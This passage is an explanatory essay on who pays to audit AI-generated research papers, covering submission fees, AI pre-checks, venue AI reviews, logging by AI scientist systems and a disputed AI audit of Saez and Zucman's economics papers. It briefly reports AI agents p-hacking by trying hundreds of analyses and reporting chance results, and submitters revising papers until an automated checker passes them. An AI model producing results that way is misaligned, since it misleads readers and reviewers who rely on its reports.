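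Other costs depend on things besides token prices. Repeating a training run still takes GPU time, and authors still need time to answer questions.

Cheaper tokens also make it cheaper to generate papers. If people spend a total of G dollars on generation and each project costs g, the number of projects is G/g. With s for the share flagged and h for the hours per adjudication, the human work is

**human hours = (G / g) × s × h**

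Suppose G stays at $1.4 million while g falls from $140 to $14. The number of projects then rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and adjudication rises from 7,900 hours to 79,000. If the token price of an audit also falls tenfold, the total model bill for audits stays the same, so the automated part of auditing would keep pace. Human adjudication would not keep pace unless s or h also fell tenfold. This assumes that people spend all the money saved on more papers, which submission limits or a lack of interest could prevent.

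Each project may also need more checking. A system can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways and report a result that looks significant only by chance, a practice known as p-hacking. An auditor can test for this by changing the data or method slightly and seeing whether the result holds. According to the Hindustan Times article, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that a paper by an AI agent needs 7,000 such checks, compared with about 50 for one by a human author.

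### Who should bear the cost

Submission fees put the cost of audits on the people who decide how many papers to send. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage low-quality AI-generated papers. A $500 fee would cover an automated audit with adjudication, at $94 to $134, but not an eight-hour human audit at $800. It would also raise the total cost of producing and submitting a $140 paper to $640. But honest authors would pay the fee too, and it would be hardest on those without grants. A fee that covered only the automated audit would be easier on them but would deter fewer bad submissions.

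Submitters can also run checks themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger recommends an AI check before posting a paper. He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of mathematics papers. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in just two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the second count is so small. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run such a check and fixed what it found. He notes that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find. A venue would still need its own audits, because a submitter can keep revising a paper until the checker passes it.

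Limits on submissions cost less than audits. The ICLR conference bans purely AI-written papers from its main programme, but its senior workshop chair, Yanan Sui, told Scientific American that conferences usually can't detect them reliably. The ban therefore depends on honest disclosure. A cap on papers per author doesn't require detecting AI, though submitters could evade it by using other people's names.

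Venues could pay for the audits, since their reputations depend on what they publish. AAAI has tried something similar with reviews, using a system built on GPT-5 to review 22,977 papers in under 24 hours. Verma reports that about one in seven committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI reviews had changed their assessment. But he warns against trusting a model's overall verdict. When he had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a conference that accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, four accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two accepted about two thirds. A venue that relied on such verdicts would save money but might learn very little, so it would do better to ask models for specific discrepancies that a person can check.

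The developers of AI scientist systems could reduce everyone's costs by making their software save complete logs. Rabanser and colleagues complain that Google released neither the code nor the logs of its operating system project, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents copied existing code. Saving a log takes little work compared with reconstructing it later. But developers cannot force users to share their logs, and users of open-source systems can switch logging off. A log requirement works better if venues reject projects submitted without logs. Some researchers will object that their logs contain private data or unpublished ideas, but venues could inspect those logs confidentially.

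Readers can pay for an audit when nobody else does, and AI makes this more realistic. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that a large replication project that once took years may soon take one graduate student a summer. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and 375 co-authors, 2026) covered 110 articles, with more than three authors for every article tested. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that AI working alone could be useful where human review is too expensive, even though it reproduced the results in only 37% of cases in their experiment. However, many readers may pay for the same audit, and those most motivated to carry one out may want the paper to fail.

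### The audit of Saez and Zucman's papers

In autumn 2026, a dispute arose over *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an anonymous website that presented an AI audit of 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their work on inequality and wealth taxes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, using the economists' data where possible. A third agent then tried to refute every reported problem and graded the ones that survived. The website listed 2,035 problems and classified 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number.

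On 28 October, six days before California was to vote on a wealth tax for billionaires, Cowen (2026) publicised the audit in a blog post of the same title and called for a "radical revaluation" of the research. Pielke recounts in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and said that other researchers had scrutinised his and Saez's public code and data for years.

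Pielke writes that the audit classed only 53 of the 147 serious problems as defects and the other 94 as contested choices. The audit also concluded that none of the problems overturned any paper's core result, although many headline figures changed.

Two entries on the website illustrate the difference. The first concerns a paper on taxing very rich households in Britain. According to the audit, the paper assumed that all of them already pay 0.2% of their wealth in tax, while the study it cited gave 1.2% for those worth £100 million to £1 billion. Using the higher figure would lower the tax's estimated revenue from £10 billion to about £8 billion. Anyone can check the 1.2% figure in the cited study. The objection in the second entry is that a paper treats corporate tax as paid entirely by shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. Rerunning the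 code cannot settle that question, because economists disagree about who ultimately pays the tax.

The website listed about 15 problems per paper in its audit of Saez and Zucman's work. When The Economist and the research-checking company Refine examined 100 randomly chosen papers that leading economics journals had accepted in 2026, they flagged about 42 issues per paper. The two audits used different methods and definitions, so the lower number doesn't show that Saez and Zucman's papers are better than average. Long lists of problems are evidently normal for AI audits of economics papers. After a brief human check, one in ten of the 100 papers had a grave error.

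Outsiders could not repeat the audit because its author released neither code nor data. Pielke supports AI replication but considers this reason enough to disregard the audit. He published the methods, data and code behind his own criticism of two climate economics papers, *A $28 Trillion Mistake*. He reports that the papers' method gives losses of $28 trillion with temperatures in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. Anyone, including those he criticizes, can run his code to check his results.

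A second AI audit may not settle a dispute over the first. The Harvard economist Jason Furman also used AI to argue that the audit was biased, according to *Proposición 40*, a column in the newspaper El Espectador. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, fears that opponents will keep answering each other's AI audits with new ones. He expects AI checks to be more useful when auditors and authors cooperate.

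Checking all 2,035 problems in the audit by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken one person 509 hours, or more than three months of full-time work, and the vote was six days away. Checking only the 147 serious problems, at two hours each, would still have taken 294 hours.

Checking a random sample would have been much faster. Economists without a stake in the dispute could have checked 100 of the 2,035 problems in 25 hours, at 15 minutes each, and estimated the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points. Three people could have done that in two days. They would have needed the auditor's calculations for any problem they could not settle from the papers and public data.
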